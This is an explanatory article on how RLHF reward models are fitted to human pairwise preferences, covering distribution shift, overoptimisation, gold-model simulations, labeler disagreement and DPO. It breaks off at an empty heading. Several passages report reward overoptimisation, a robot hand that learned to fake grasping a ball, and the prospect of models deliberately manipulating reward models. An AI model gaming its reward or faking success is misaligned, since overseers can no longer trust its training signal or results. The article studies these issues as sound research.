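# Reward models trained on pairwise human preferences, and how they fare as the policy changes

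## What is a reward model, and whose responses is it trained on?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response to it and outputs a single number, the reward. Developers train it on human judgements of which of two responses to the same prompt is better, so that the response people prefer tends to get the higher reward. They then use the reward to train another network, the policy, which produces the responses. The policy here is a language model unless the text says otherwise. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

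RLHF in its present form dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and co-authors applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time. They say it is appealing because recognising good behaviour is easier than demonstrating it or writing a reward function by hand.

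A reward model learns only from pairs of responses that people have judged. Those responses usually come from a different policy than the one the reward model will later train, or from an earlier version of that policy.

### One prompt through the procedure

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, a nervous 20-year-old man asks a dating-advice forum for tips on his first ever date, which is the next day with a girl he met at a festival. They will cycle half an hour to the beach. The post is the prompt, and a summary of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) is the response.

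The procedure starts from a supervised policy, which is a pretrained language model that the developers have trained further to imitate example responses. Here, the examples were summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. The supervised policy's summary of the beach post mentions the girl, the beach and the question of what to bring and do. A policy that had already gone through RLHF wrote a summary that also says that this is the poster's first date, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited.

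Next, a person compares the two summaries. Stiennon and colleagues print them as samples without reporting which was preferred, so suppose that a labeler prefers the fuller one, which gives us one comparison. In the actual project, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they read the post, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The judgements were still noisy, and labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons.

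The team built the reward model from a supervised policy by adding an output layer that produces one number. Training adjusts the weights until the difference between two responses' scores approximates the log odds that a person prefers the first to the second, a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model. If one summary scores 1.0 and another scores 0.2, the difference of 0.8 means a labeler has about a 69% chance of preferring the first.

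In the last step the reward model takes over from the labelers. A copy of the supervised policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The policy's weights $\phi$ change so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

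where

- $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, and $y$ is a response that the policy writes to it;
- $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy in training assigns to that response;
- $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the supervised policy assigns to it (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning);
- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, with weights $\theta$ that stay fixed during this step;
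- $\beta$ is a coefficient that sets the price of moving away from the supervised policy;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the policy's responses.

The logarithm in the second term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence from the supervised policy. It measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the supervised policy's. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a narrow set of responses and to keep its responses from becoming too different from those in the reward model's training data.

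In their own runs with the same reward model, lowering the coefficient let the policy move further from the supervised policy: 3.8 nats at $\beta = 0.10$, 9.4 at $\beta = 0.07$, and 19 at $\beta = 0.05$. At 19 nats, a typical summary is about $e^{19}$, or 180 million, times as probable under the trained policy as under the supervised one. Over 48 tokens, that is a factor of roughly 1.5 per token, so each word choice has shifted only modestly, but the supervised policy would almost never have written the whole summary.

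Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same procedure to general instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Their labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. For the main InstructGPT models, they also added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text, because RLHF alone had lowered its scores on some public benchmarks.

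### On-policy data, distribution shift and overoptimisation

In the objective above, the policy $\pi_\phi$ generates $y$, so every update to the policy changes the reward model's inputs but not the reward model.

Data are on-policy if the policy being trained produced them, and off-policy if another policy or an earlier version did. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that people who work with comparisons use "on-policy" loosely. In reinforcement learning proper, on-policy data for an update come from the latest version of the policy, but practitioners often call comparisons on-policy if they come from the current family of models. Under the strict definition, the policy in RLHF trains on-policy, on responses it has just written, whereas the reward model's comparisons are off-policy from the policy's first update onwards.

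Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it is used on. A reward model is trained on the responses in the comparisons, then used to score whatever the policy writes as it changes. The coverage of the comparisons is how well they include the kinds of response that the optimised policy will produce.

Developers fear that poor coverage will lead to overoptimisation, in which further training raises the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with length. If the longer answer is always the better one in the comparisons, the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, and the policy lengthens its answers past the point where length helps. The data contains no answers that long, so no comparison shows that they are worse. Stiennon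 and colleagues found overoptimisation using human judges. After enough training against one of their earlier reward models, its scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

The KL penalty guards against this, though perhaps more weakly than its place in the objective suggests. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not raise the policy's true quality at a given distance from its starting point, and that its effect resembled stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

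### Where the compared responses come from

Reward models are most often trained on responses from the supervised policy, because it exists before any reward model does. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from supervised policies and some from policies already trained with PPO.

Stiennon and colleagues list their sources pair by pair. They trained four generations of reward model, each on all the labels they had so far. Besides human-written reference summaries and samples from supervised policies, they used best-of-N sampling, in which the supervised policy writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They also used policies from earlier rounds of reinforcement learning. Adding up their label counts gives this mix:

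| Generation of reward model | Comparisons | Only references and supervised policies | Some best-of-N, no reinforcement learning | At least one response from a reinforcement-learning policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 41,914 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Third | 47,145 | 80.9% | 13.5% | 5.5% |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 62.8% | 14.5% | 22.7% |

Even for the fourth generation, more than three-fifths of the comparisons involved no optimised response. None involved the final policy, which was trained after the reward model. The most similar policies in the data came from the previous round. One of these had moved 19 nats from the supervised policy, compared with 18 for the final policy of the same size, so the data included responses from a policy about as far from the supervised one. Those responses may still have differed in kind from the final policy's, since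 training against a new reward model can change the policy in new ways. The team had no systematic plan for the mix of comparisons and chose what seemed best at the time.

Other developers start with comparisons of responses that their own policy did not produce. Public datasets often pool responses from many popular models. Some datasets start as ratings of single responses, which are later made into pairs. According to Lambert, the UltraFeedback dataset and its derivatives pair the best-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Meta started with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons for Llama 2 and kept them in the training mixture throughout.

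Lambert reports a working assumption in the field that the best comparisons use responses from recent checkpoints of the model in training. He cites research in its favour but concedes that the need for such data is not well documented. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them, so outsiders can check little of this.

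### Collecting once or repeatedly

Developers can collect comparisons once, fit one reward model and train one policy against it, so all the human judgements predate the optimised policy. In iterated RLHF, they have labelers compare responses from the latest policy, refit the reward model and train the policy again. The usual reason for the extra rounds, given in the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), is that the initial policy's outputs mostly get low rewards, so the reward model can become miscalibrated at the high rewards the policy later reaches.

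Anthropic was early to collect comparisons in repeated rounds. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) at first used comparisons mostly from context-distilled models, trained to behave as if a long instructive prompt preceded every conversation. Later comparisons came from best-of-N sampling and then from successive RLHF policies, with crowdworkers interacting with several snapshots at once. Anthropic trained a new model in each round instead of continuing with the old one.

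*Llama 2* (2023) describes a larger effort at Meta, with 14 weekly batches and more than a million comparisons, using responses from increasingly capable chat models. As the models improved, labelers marked many more pairs as nearly equal or said they were unsure. Fresh comparisons are therefore harder to judge, although they are closer to the current policy's output.

Human preference judgements are also expensive. Lambert says a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. On that timetable, a policy can change a lot between one set of human judgements and the next.

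### Gold reward models in place of people

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a policy's responses at many points in training. The differences in quality are small, so each measurement takes many human labels. To avoid collecting that many, Gao and colleagues used a model instead of human labelers.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treats the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth and calls this model the gold reward model. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of policy responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The paper holds out a tenth of the pairs for testing and uses the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which fill the role of the reward model in ordinary RLHF. It then optimises policies against a proxy and scores the same responses with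 the gold model. Wherever the proxy score rises and the gold score falls, the policy is overoptimising.

The method is still in use. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 pairs of responses from one fixed policy. For the evaluation, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. This gave them over a million gold-scored responses, about sixteen times the number of comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset.

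Such a simulation leaves out errors in the human labels. Gao and colleagues call this its main limitation, and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A gold model that made the same mistake as the human labelers would score this as a success. Random errors are easier to simulate. Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random, with probabilities that depended on the gold scores, which changed about a third of the labels. Averaging over many comparisons removes this noise, but not an error that most labelers share.

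Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models correlate with one another. Their gold model and proxies are all derived from GPT-3, so a proxy may track its gold model more closely than it would track people, and the simulation would understate the problem. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for the gold model and proxies (Llama and Qwen), which should weaken this objection. The gold model is itself a reward model with a limited training set, so its score also becomes a less reliable stand-in for human opinion as the policy moves away from that set.

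Some of the simulations also don't include policy training. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from the fixed policy, and left tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work. Gao and colleagues did train policies, but they didn't expect models of that strength to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they advise caution in extrapolating to models that could.

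### The questions at issue

RLHF relies on a reward model to score responses accurately, including responses that its training comparisons may not contain. Whether that is reasonable depends on three questions. The first is whether judging a response is easier to learn than writing one, for a network as well as for a person. The second is whether the reward model's scores stay accurate as the policy moves away from the responses in the comparisons. The third is whether new comparisons of the current policy's responses can restore any accuracy the reward model loses.

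## How is a reward model fitted to pairs ranked by people?

A comparison records which of two responses a person preferred, but not a score for either. To get scores from these records, developers assume a formula that uses the two responses' scores to calculate the probability that a person prefers one over the other. They then look for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable.

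The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model from the beach example, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. It gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$. A judge prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{p_a}{p_a + p_b}$$

A network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so it is convenient to write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and let the network produce $r_i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_a}$ then gives

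$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale, on which a gap of 1 would be about 174 Elo points.

A reward model's network computes $r_\theta(x,y)$ from the text of the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. It has no separate parameter for each response, whereas a chess league gives each player a separate rating, fitted to that player's games. The reward model can therefore score a response that nobody has compared with any other, as RLHF requires.

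### The loss and its gradient

Call the response that the labeler chose $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$, and let $\Delta = r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)$ be the gap between their scores. The reward model assigns probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ to the choice that the labeler made. Maximum likelihood means choosing the weights $\theta$ that make the product of these probabilities, over all the comparisons, as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

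$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

For a single comparison, the gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_r)\big]$$

Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which widens the reward gap $\Delta$ in favour of the chosen response. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ scales the step and equals the probability that the reward model had assigned to the person preferring the rejected response.

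| Gap before the update | Probability of the labeler's choice | Loss | Factor in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

If the bracket is the same size, a pair that the reward model gets confidently wrong moves the weights twenty times as far as one it gets confidently right. The factor never exceeds 1, so even a pair the model gets badly wrong moves the weights at most twice as far as one it is undecided about.

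This emphasis speeds up learning when the labels are correct. But if a labeler mislabels an easy pair, a good reward model will assign a much higher score to the response the labeler rejected, and the mistaken label will get nearly full weight. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) lists sensitivity to noisy data as one weakness of Bradley–Terry training.

### One update in numbers

In the earlier example with two summaries of the beach post, the labeler prefers the fuller one. A tiny hypothetical reward model reduces each summary to two numbers, for detail and brevity. The fuller summary has detail 3 and brevity 1, and the shorter one has detail 1 and brevity 3. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights start at 0.2 for detail and 0.5 for brevity.

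1. The fuller summary scores $0.2\times3 + 0.5\times1 = 1.1$, and the shorter one scores $0.2\times1 + 0.5\times3 = 1.7$. The gap is −0.6.
2. The reward model therefore gives the labeler's choice a probability of $\sigma(-0.6) = 35\%$. The loss is 1.04 and the factor is 0.65.
3. The bracket in the gradient is the difference between the two summaries' features, which is +2 for detail and −2 for brevity. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on detail rises by $0.1\times0.65\times2 = 0.13$ to 0.33, and the weight on brevity falls by the same amount to 0.37.
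4. The new scores are 1.36 and 1.44. The labeler's choice now has a probability of 48%, and the loss is 0.74.

If the initial scores had been reversed, giving a gap of +0.6, the factor would have been 0.35 and the weights would have moved about half as far.

The update also changed the scores of summaries of every other post. The labeler may have preferred the fuller summary because it mentions that this is a first date, but the comparison doesn't record the reason, so the update raises the scores of detailed summaries in general. Only further comparisons, such as pairs in which the more detailed summary is worse, can correct this.

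In practice, each update averages over many pairs. For *Llama 2*, Meta used batches of 512 pairs and a maximum learning rate of 0.000005 for its largest model. Meta went through the data once, because longer training led to overfitting. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a single pass is most common.

Suppose many people judge the same pair and a share $q$ of them prefer the first response. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals $q$, which means a gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ between the two responses' rewards. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes minimising the loss as equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the human labels and the predicted win probabilities. If only one person judges a pair, the recorded share for the preferred response is 100%, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens.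 Conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gap during the first pass through the data, but on later passes the network can start to memorise individual pairs.

### Why only gaps within a prompt count

Suppose that we add a constant $c(x)$ to the scores of all responses to a prompt, with a different constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in every comparison:

$$\big[r_\theta(x,y_c)+c(x)\big]-\big[r_\theta(x,y_r)+c(x)\big] = r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)$$

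Labelers never compare responses to different prompts, so adding a separate constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the loss, and the comparisons can't determine those constants. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, give the example of a very good response to one request that scores 1 while a mediocre response to another scores 100.

In principle, adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not harm the policy, which is rewarded for giving better responses to that prompt and gains the same amount whatever it writes. But reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate their gradients from small batches that mix many prompts, so large differences in the level or spread of the scores add noise and can make training unstable. Developers therefore normalise the scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the example responses written by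 labelers had an average score of zero. This fixes one overall constant but leaves differences between prompts.

Kutalev and Markoff tried rescaling the scores by a moving average and standard deviation, but training often still diverged suddenly. Normalising the advantages within each batch worked much better. An advantage is how far a response's score exceeds the algorithm's estimate for that prompt. However, once the scores stopped rising, the updates became chaotic while staying as large as before, and the policy slowly deteriorated unless the developers stopped training in time or lowered the learning rate.

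The missing constants can also mislead developers who use scores to choose prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to train on prompts that were hard for the policy, and at first chose those with the lowest average scores. But longer conversations got systematically lower scores whatever their difficulty, and the selection contained four times too many roleplay and romantic prompts. The team switched to prompts where the scores of several responses varied most. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change this variation.

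The constants aren't entirely arbitrary, though, because one network computes all the scores. Meta asked labelers to rate individual Llama 2 responses on a seven-point scale and found that average reward scores tracked the ratings well. So averages over many prompts can be informative, even though the loss doesn't guarantee it.

Kutalev and Markoff go further and say that even the gaps between scores aren't comparable across prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model they should be, since a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, whatever the prompt. Their warning applies to reward models that fit the comparisons imperfectly, for instance after overfitting has stretched some gaps more than others.

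### The network that produces the score

Almost all reward models are converted language models. A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and a final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this final layer with a scalar head, a linear layer with a single output. They feed in the prompt and the response together and take the score at the last token, usually a special end-of-text token, because the network has processed the whole response only at that point. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this as the standard recipe and notes that the outputs at all earlier tokens are discarded.

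The head is tiny compared with the rest of the network, so nearly everything the reward model can detect in a response depends on the underlying language model. For this reason, Meta started its Llama 2 reward models from checkpoints of the chat model. A reward model with less factual information than the policy might give high scores to made-up facts that it could not detect.

The new head starts untrained, and Kutalev and Markoff found that training it together with all the other weights damaged the language model in the early stages. They therefore trained the head alone first, with the other weights frozen. They also tried training only the head and a small set of added weights (LoRA adapters), which saved memory and gave reward models of about the same quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, and used one with 6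 billion instead.

### Rankings and strengths of preference

Labelers can rank $K$ responses instead of choosing between two, as they did for Ouyang and colleagues. Each ranking implies an outcome for every pair of responses, which gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons.

These comparisons overlap heavily, since each response appears in $K-1$ of them. When the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together in a single update and averaging their losses:

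$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

The division stops prompts with many responses from dominating. Grouping also saves computation, because the network processes each response only once, however many pairs it appears in. Another option, used for the Starling reward models, is to fit the whole ranking at once with the Plackett–Luce model, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two responses.

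Labelers can also say how strongly they prefer a response. The plain loss ignores this and treats a landslide the same as a close call. For Llama 2, labelers marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta added a margin $m$ that depends on the mark:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

Meta tried two sets of margins, one running from 0 for the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest, and the other from 0 to 3. With the larger set, training keeps widening the score gap in pairs with a clear preference, because a "significantly better" pair that already has a gap of 3 still gets a factor of 0.5 in the gradient, compared with 0.05 under the plain loss.

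The margin raised accuracy only slightly. On the helpfulness test set, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the labeler's choice higher rose from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. The large margins helped most on the clearest pairs, raising accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%, but slightly lowered it on the closest pairs. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, and Meta cautioned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to a change like this. In addition, the gap between two scores no longer equals the log odds of the preference, because it includes the margin. Margins have not become standard practice, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the term because its benefit shrank as the data grew.

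### Scoring each response alone or both together

The reward models described so far are pointwise, meaning that the network scores each response separately and the two scores are compared only in the loss. A pairwise model takes both responses as one input and predicts directly which is better. Nie and colleagues trained one model of each kind, both starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

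Their pointwise model uses the loss derived above. Their pairwise model outputs one number $s_\theta(x,y_0,y_1)$ for the two responses together, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairwise}} = -\left[\,t\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_0,y_1)\big) + (1-t)\log\big(1-\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_0,y_1)\big)\big)\right]$$

where $t$ is 1 if the labeler preferred $y_0$ and 0 if the labeler preferred $y_1$. This is ordinary yes-or-no classification, with no score for either response on its own.

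A pairwise model can check two responses against each other, for example when they give different dates for the same event. It can also represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which single scores cannot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists circular preferences and ties among what Bradley–Terry scores leave out. On pairs where three labelers all agreed, the trained pairwise models in *CharacterFlywheel* were right 72–73% of the time and the pointwise ones about 71%.

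A pairwise model may also prefer a different response when the order of the two is swapped. Nie and colleagues randomized the position of the better response during training, so that position carried no information about which was better. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) runs a network on both orders and takes the difference between the two outputs, so the order doesn't affect which response is preferred. It too reports better agreement with people than scoring each response directly.

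Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, but a pairwise model doesn't supply one. The paper on prefix bias mentions a workaround, which is to leave the second response empty during PPO. But the model was trained on pairs of real responses, so this gives it a kind of input it wasn't trained on. Nie and colleagues trained the policy using only the pointwise scores. They used the pairwise model when evaluating new policies, as a second check in case the policy had learned to exploit the pointwise model.

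### How labeler disagreement limits accuracy

Part of the gap between 71% accuracy and 100% comes from the labels, because people disagree about which response is better. Suppose a share $q$ of labelers prefer the first response in a pair. The best possible reward model gives the higher score to the response that most labelers prefer, so it matches a randomly chosen labeler with probability $q$ or $1-q$, whichever is larger. If labelers split 60–40, no reward model can do better than 60% on that pair.

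The highest accuracy a reward model can reach on a whole dataset depends on how labelers' disagreement is spread across the pairs. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If labelers split in the same proportion on every pair, that proportion would be about 84–16, and a perfect reward model would reach 84%. Labelers might instead be unanimous on about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. The agreement rate would be the same, but a perfect reward model would reach only 73%.

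The team's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy. This is about the rate at which one labeler agrees with another, but the best achievable accuracy could be the same or more than ten points higher. Accuracy fell to 69.6% on labelers whose judgements were not in the training data, so some of what the models had learned was specific to the labelers they were trained on.

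Near-equal pairs have the lowest ceiling. If the true gap in quality is small, people split almost evenly, and what separates the responses is often a detail that is hard for the network to detect. Meta's 2023 results for Llama 2 show the effect, with each reward model tested on comparisons of its own kind:

| Labeler's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
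|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

A reward model's average accuracy depends heavily on the mix of pairs. Llama 2's later batches had a rising share of pairs whose responses were close in quality, which would lower the average even if the reward model got no worse. A fair test of a reward model on a newer policy's responses has to account for this.

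Meta argues that accuracy on the clearer pairs matters most for improving the policy. Close pairs still take up a good deal of training, because when the reward model scores two responses about equally, the pair's gradient has a factor of about 0.5 each time it comes up. When the labels are split almost evenly, these updates push in opposite directions and largely cancel.

In a more recent comparison, Nie and colleagues took pairs from real user conversations and had three labelers judge each one. They tested the reward models both against one randomly picked label per pair and on only the pairs where all three labelers agreed.

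| Labels used for training | Pointwise, one random label | Pointwise, unanimous pairs | Pairwise, one random label | Pairwise, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

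The pointwise model seemed to gain almost nothing from training when it was tested against single labels, but it gained about four points on the unanimous pairs. Noise in the single labels had hidden most of the improvement, so a developer who tested only against them might have concluded that the new data was worthless.

Noise mattered much less in training than in testing. Reward models trained on one random label per pair did about as well as those trained only on unanimous pairs, presumably because random errors average out over many comparisons. The labelers judged how engaging a reply was, which is a matter of taste, and Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

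Other developers filter out disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected, with three to five labelers for each pair. The team kept the three judgements that agreed best, discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart, and left ties out of reward model training. Meta also removed pairs with similar responses when it trained the reward model for Llama 3. This filtering gives cleaner labels but leaves fewer close calls in the training data. If a developer filters the test set the same way, measured accuracy will also be higher than on unfiltered pairs.

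### Where these reward models are still used

In 2025 and 2026, developers have two main alternatives to a scalar reward model trained on human comparisons. One is an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. Wang and colleagues note that this works only when an answer can be verified. No rule can decide whether a story is engaging, so they still see a need for human preferences in tasks like this. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, even though these companies had the strongest language models and could have used them to label the data.

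The second alternative is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment of the responses before giving its verdict. Evidence on which kind is more accurate is mixed. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on standard tests, but Wang and colleagues improved on their own scalar reward models by training generative ones on the same human comparisons. Scalar models need less compute because they give a score without writing any text, which matters when a policy produces huge numbers of responses in training. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) proposes combining the two for efficiency.

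Scalar reward models are still used at large scale for open-ended conversation. Nie and colleagues used theirs to select training examples and guide reinforcement learning over 15 successive versions of a policy that served millions of people. Sometimes a carefully prompted language model now labels the comparisons instead of people, but the loss is the same.

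## Is judging responses easier to learn than writing them?

People can often tell that a summary is good without being able to write one as good. RLHF relies on networks having a similar advantage, so that comparisons too few to teach a policy to write well can still teach a reward model to judge. This intuition combines four claims:

- Judging a response takes less computation than writing one.
- People give comparisons more cheaply and reliably than demonstrations, which are example responses they write themselves.
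- A network needs fewer examples to learn to score responses than to learn to write them.
- A network trained to score responses copes better with unfamiliar ones than a network trained to write, given the same comparisons.

Each claim can hold without the others. For example, a task may be quick to check for someone who knows the rule, yet a network may need many comparisons to learn that rule.

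### Checking and searching

The computational claim is clearest for puzzles such as the Hamiltonian cycle, where the task is to find a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start, using only the network's connections. A program can check a proposed route through 20 points by going down the list once and confirming that no point repeats and that every step follows a connection. To find a route, it may have to search among about $6\times10^{16}$ possible orders. Some algorithms are faster than trying every order, but if the widely believed conjecture P ≠ NP is true, none is fast on all large networks. AI researchers use the term "generation–verification gap" for the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one.

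*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), a research plan from DeepMind, assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, where "easier" can mean less labour, fewer insights or lower computational complexity. If so, people can train a policy to do things they could not do themselves. Demonstrators need to know roughly the best way to do a task, so a policy that imitates them will rarely become much better than they are. People who judge only outcomes also don't have to work out which earlier steps led to success, because the reinforcement-learning algorithm does that.

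The plan includes an exception for yes-or-no questions. Anyone who can tell whether "yes" is right can also give the right answer. Judging becomes easier than answering again if the answer must include an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

Leike and colleagues base the assumption that judging responses is easier than writing them on intuition. Even if it is true, comparisons may be unreliable. In OpenAI's summarisation and InstructGPT projects, labelers agreed with one another only 72–73% of the time, and labelers who agree can still be wrong. A comparison also conveys at most one bit of information, while a demonstration specifies every word of a response. Comparisons could therefore cost more in total than demonstrations, even if each one is much cheaper.

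### Turning the policy into its own reward model

The claims about learning are easier to test, because researchers can train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and see whether it does worse. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023.

DPO starts from the RLHF objective, with the KL penalty measured from a reference policy, usually the supervised policy. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises this objective is

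$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward function, which its own probabilities determine. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model like any other constant for that prompt. This leaves a loss that contains only the policy's probabilities:

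$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The term $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. Researchers call networks with a scalar head, like those in the previous section, explicit reward models.

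Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and DPO trains on the two summaries of the beach post. To predict with 73% confidence that people prefer the fuller summary, the implicit rewards must differ by 1. The odds of writing the fuller summary rather than the shorter one must then be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times what they are under the reference policy. If this came entirely from raising the probability of a 48-token summary, each token would become about 1.23 times as probable on average. An explicit reward model can produce the same gap by changing the two summaries' scores, without changing the probability of writing either one.

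### The puzzle of the extra step

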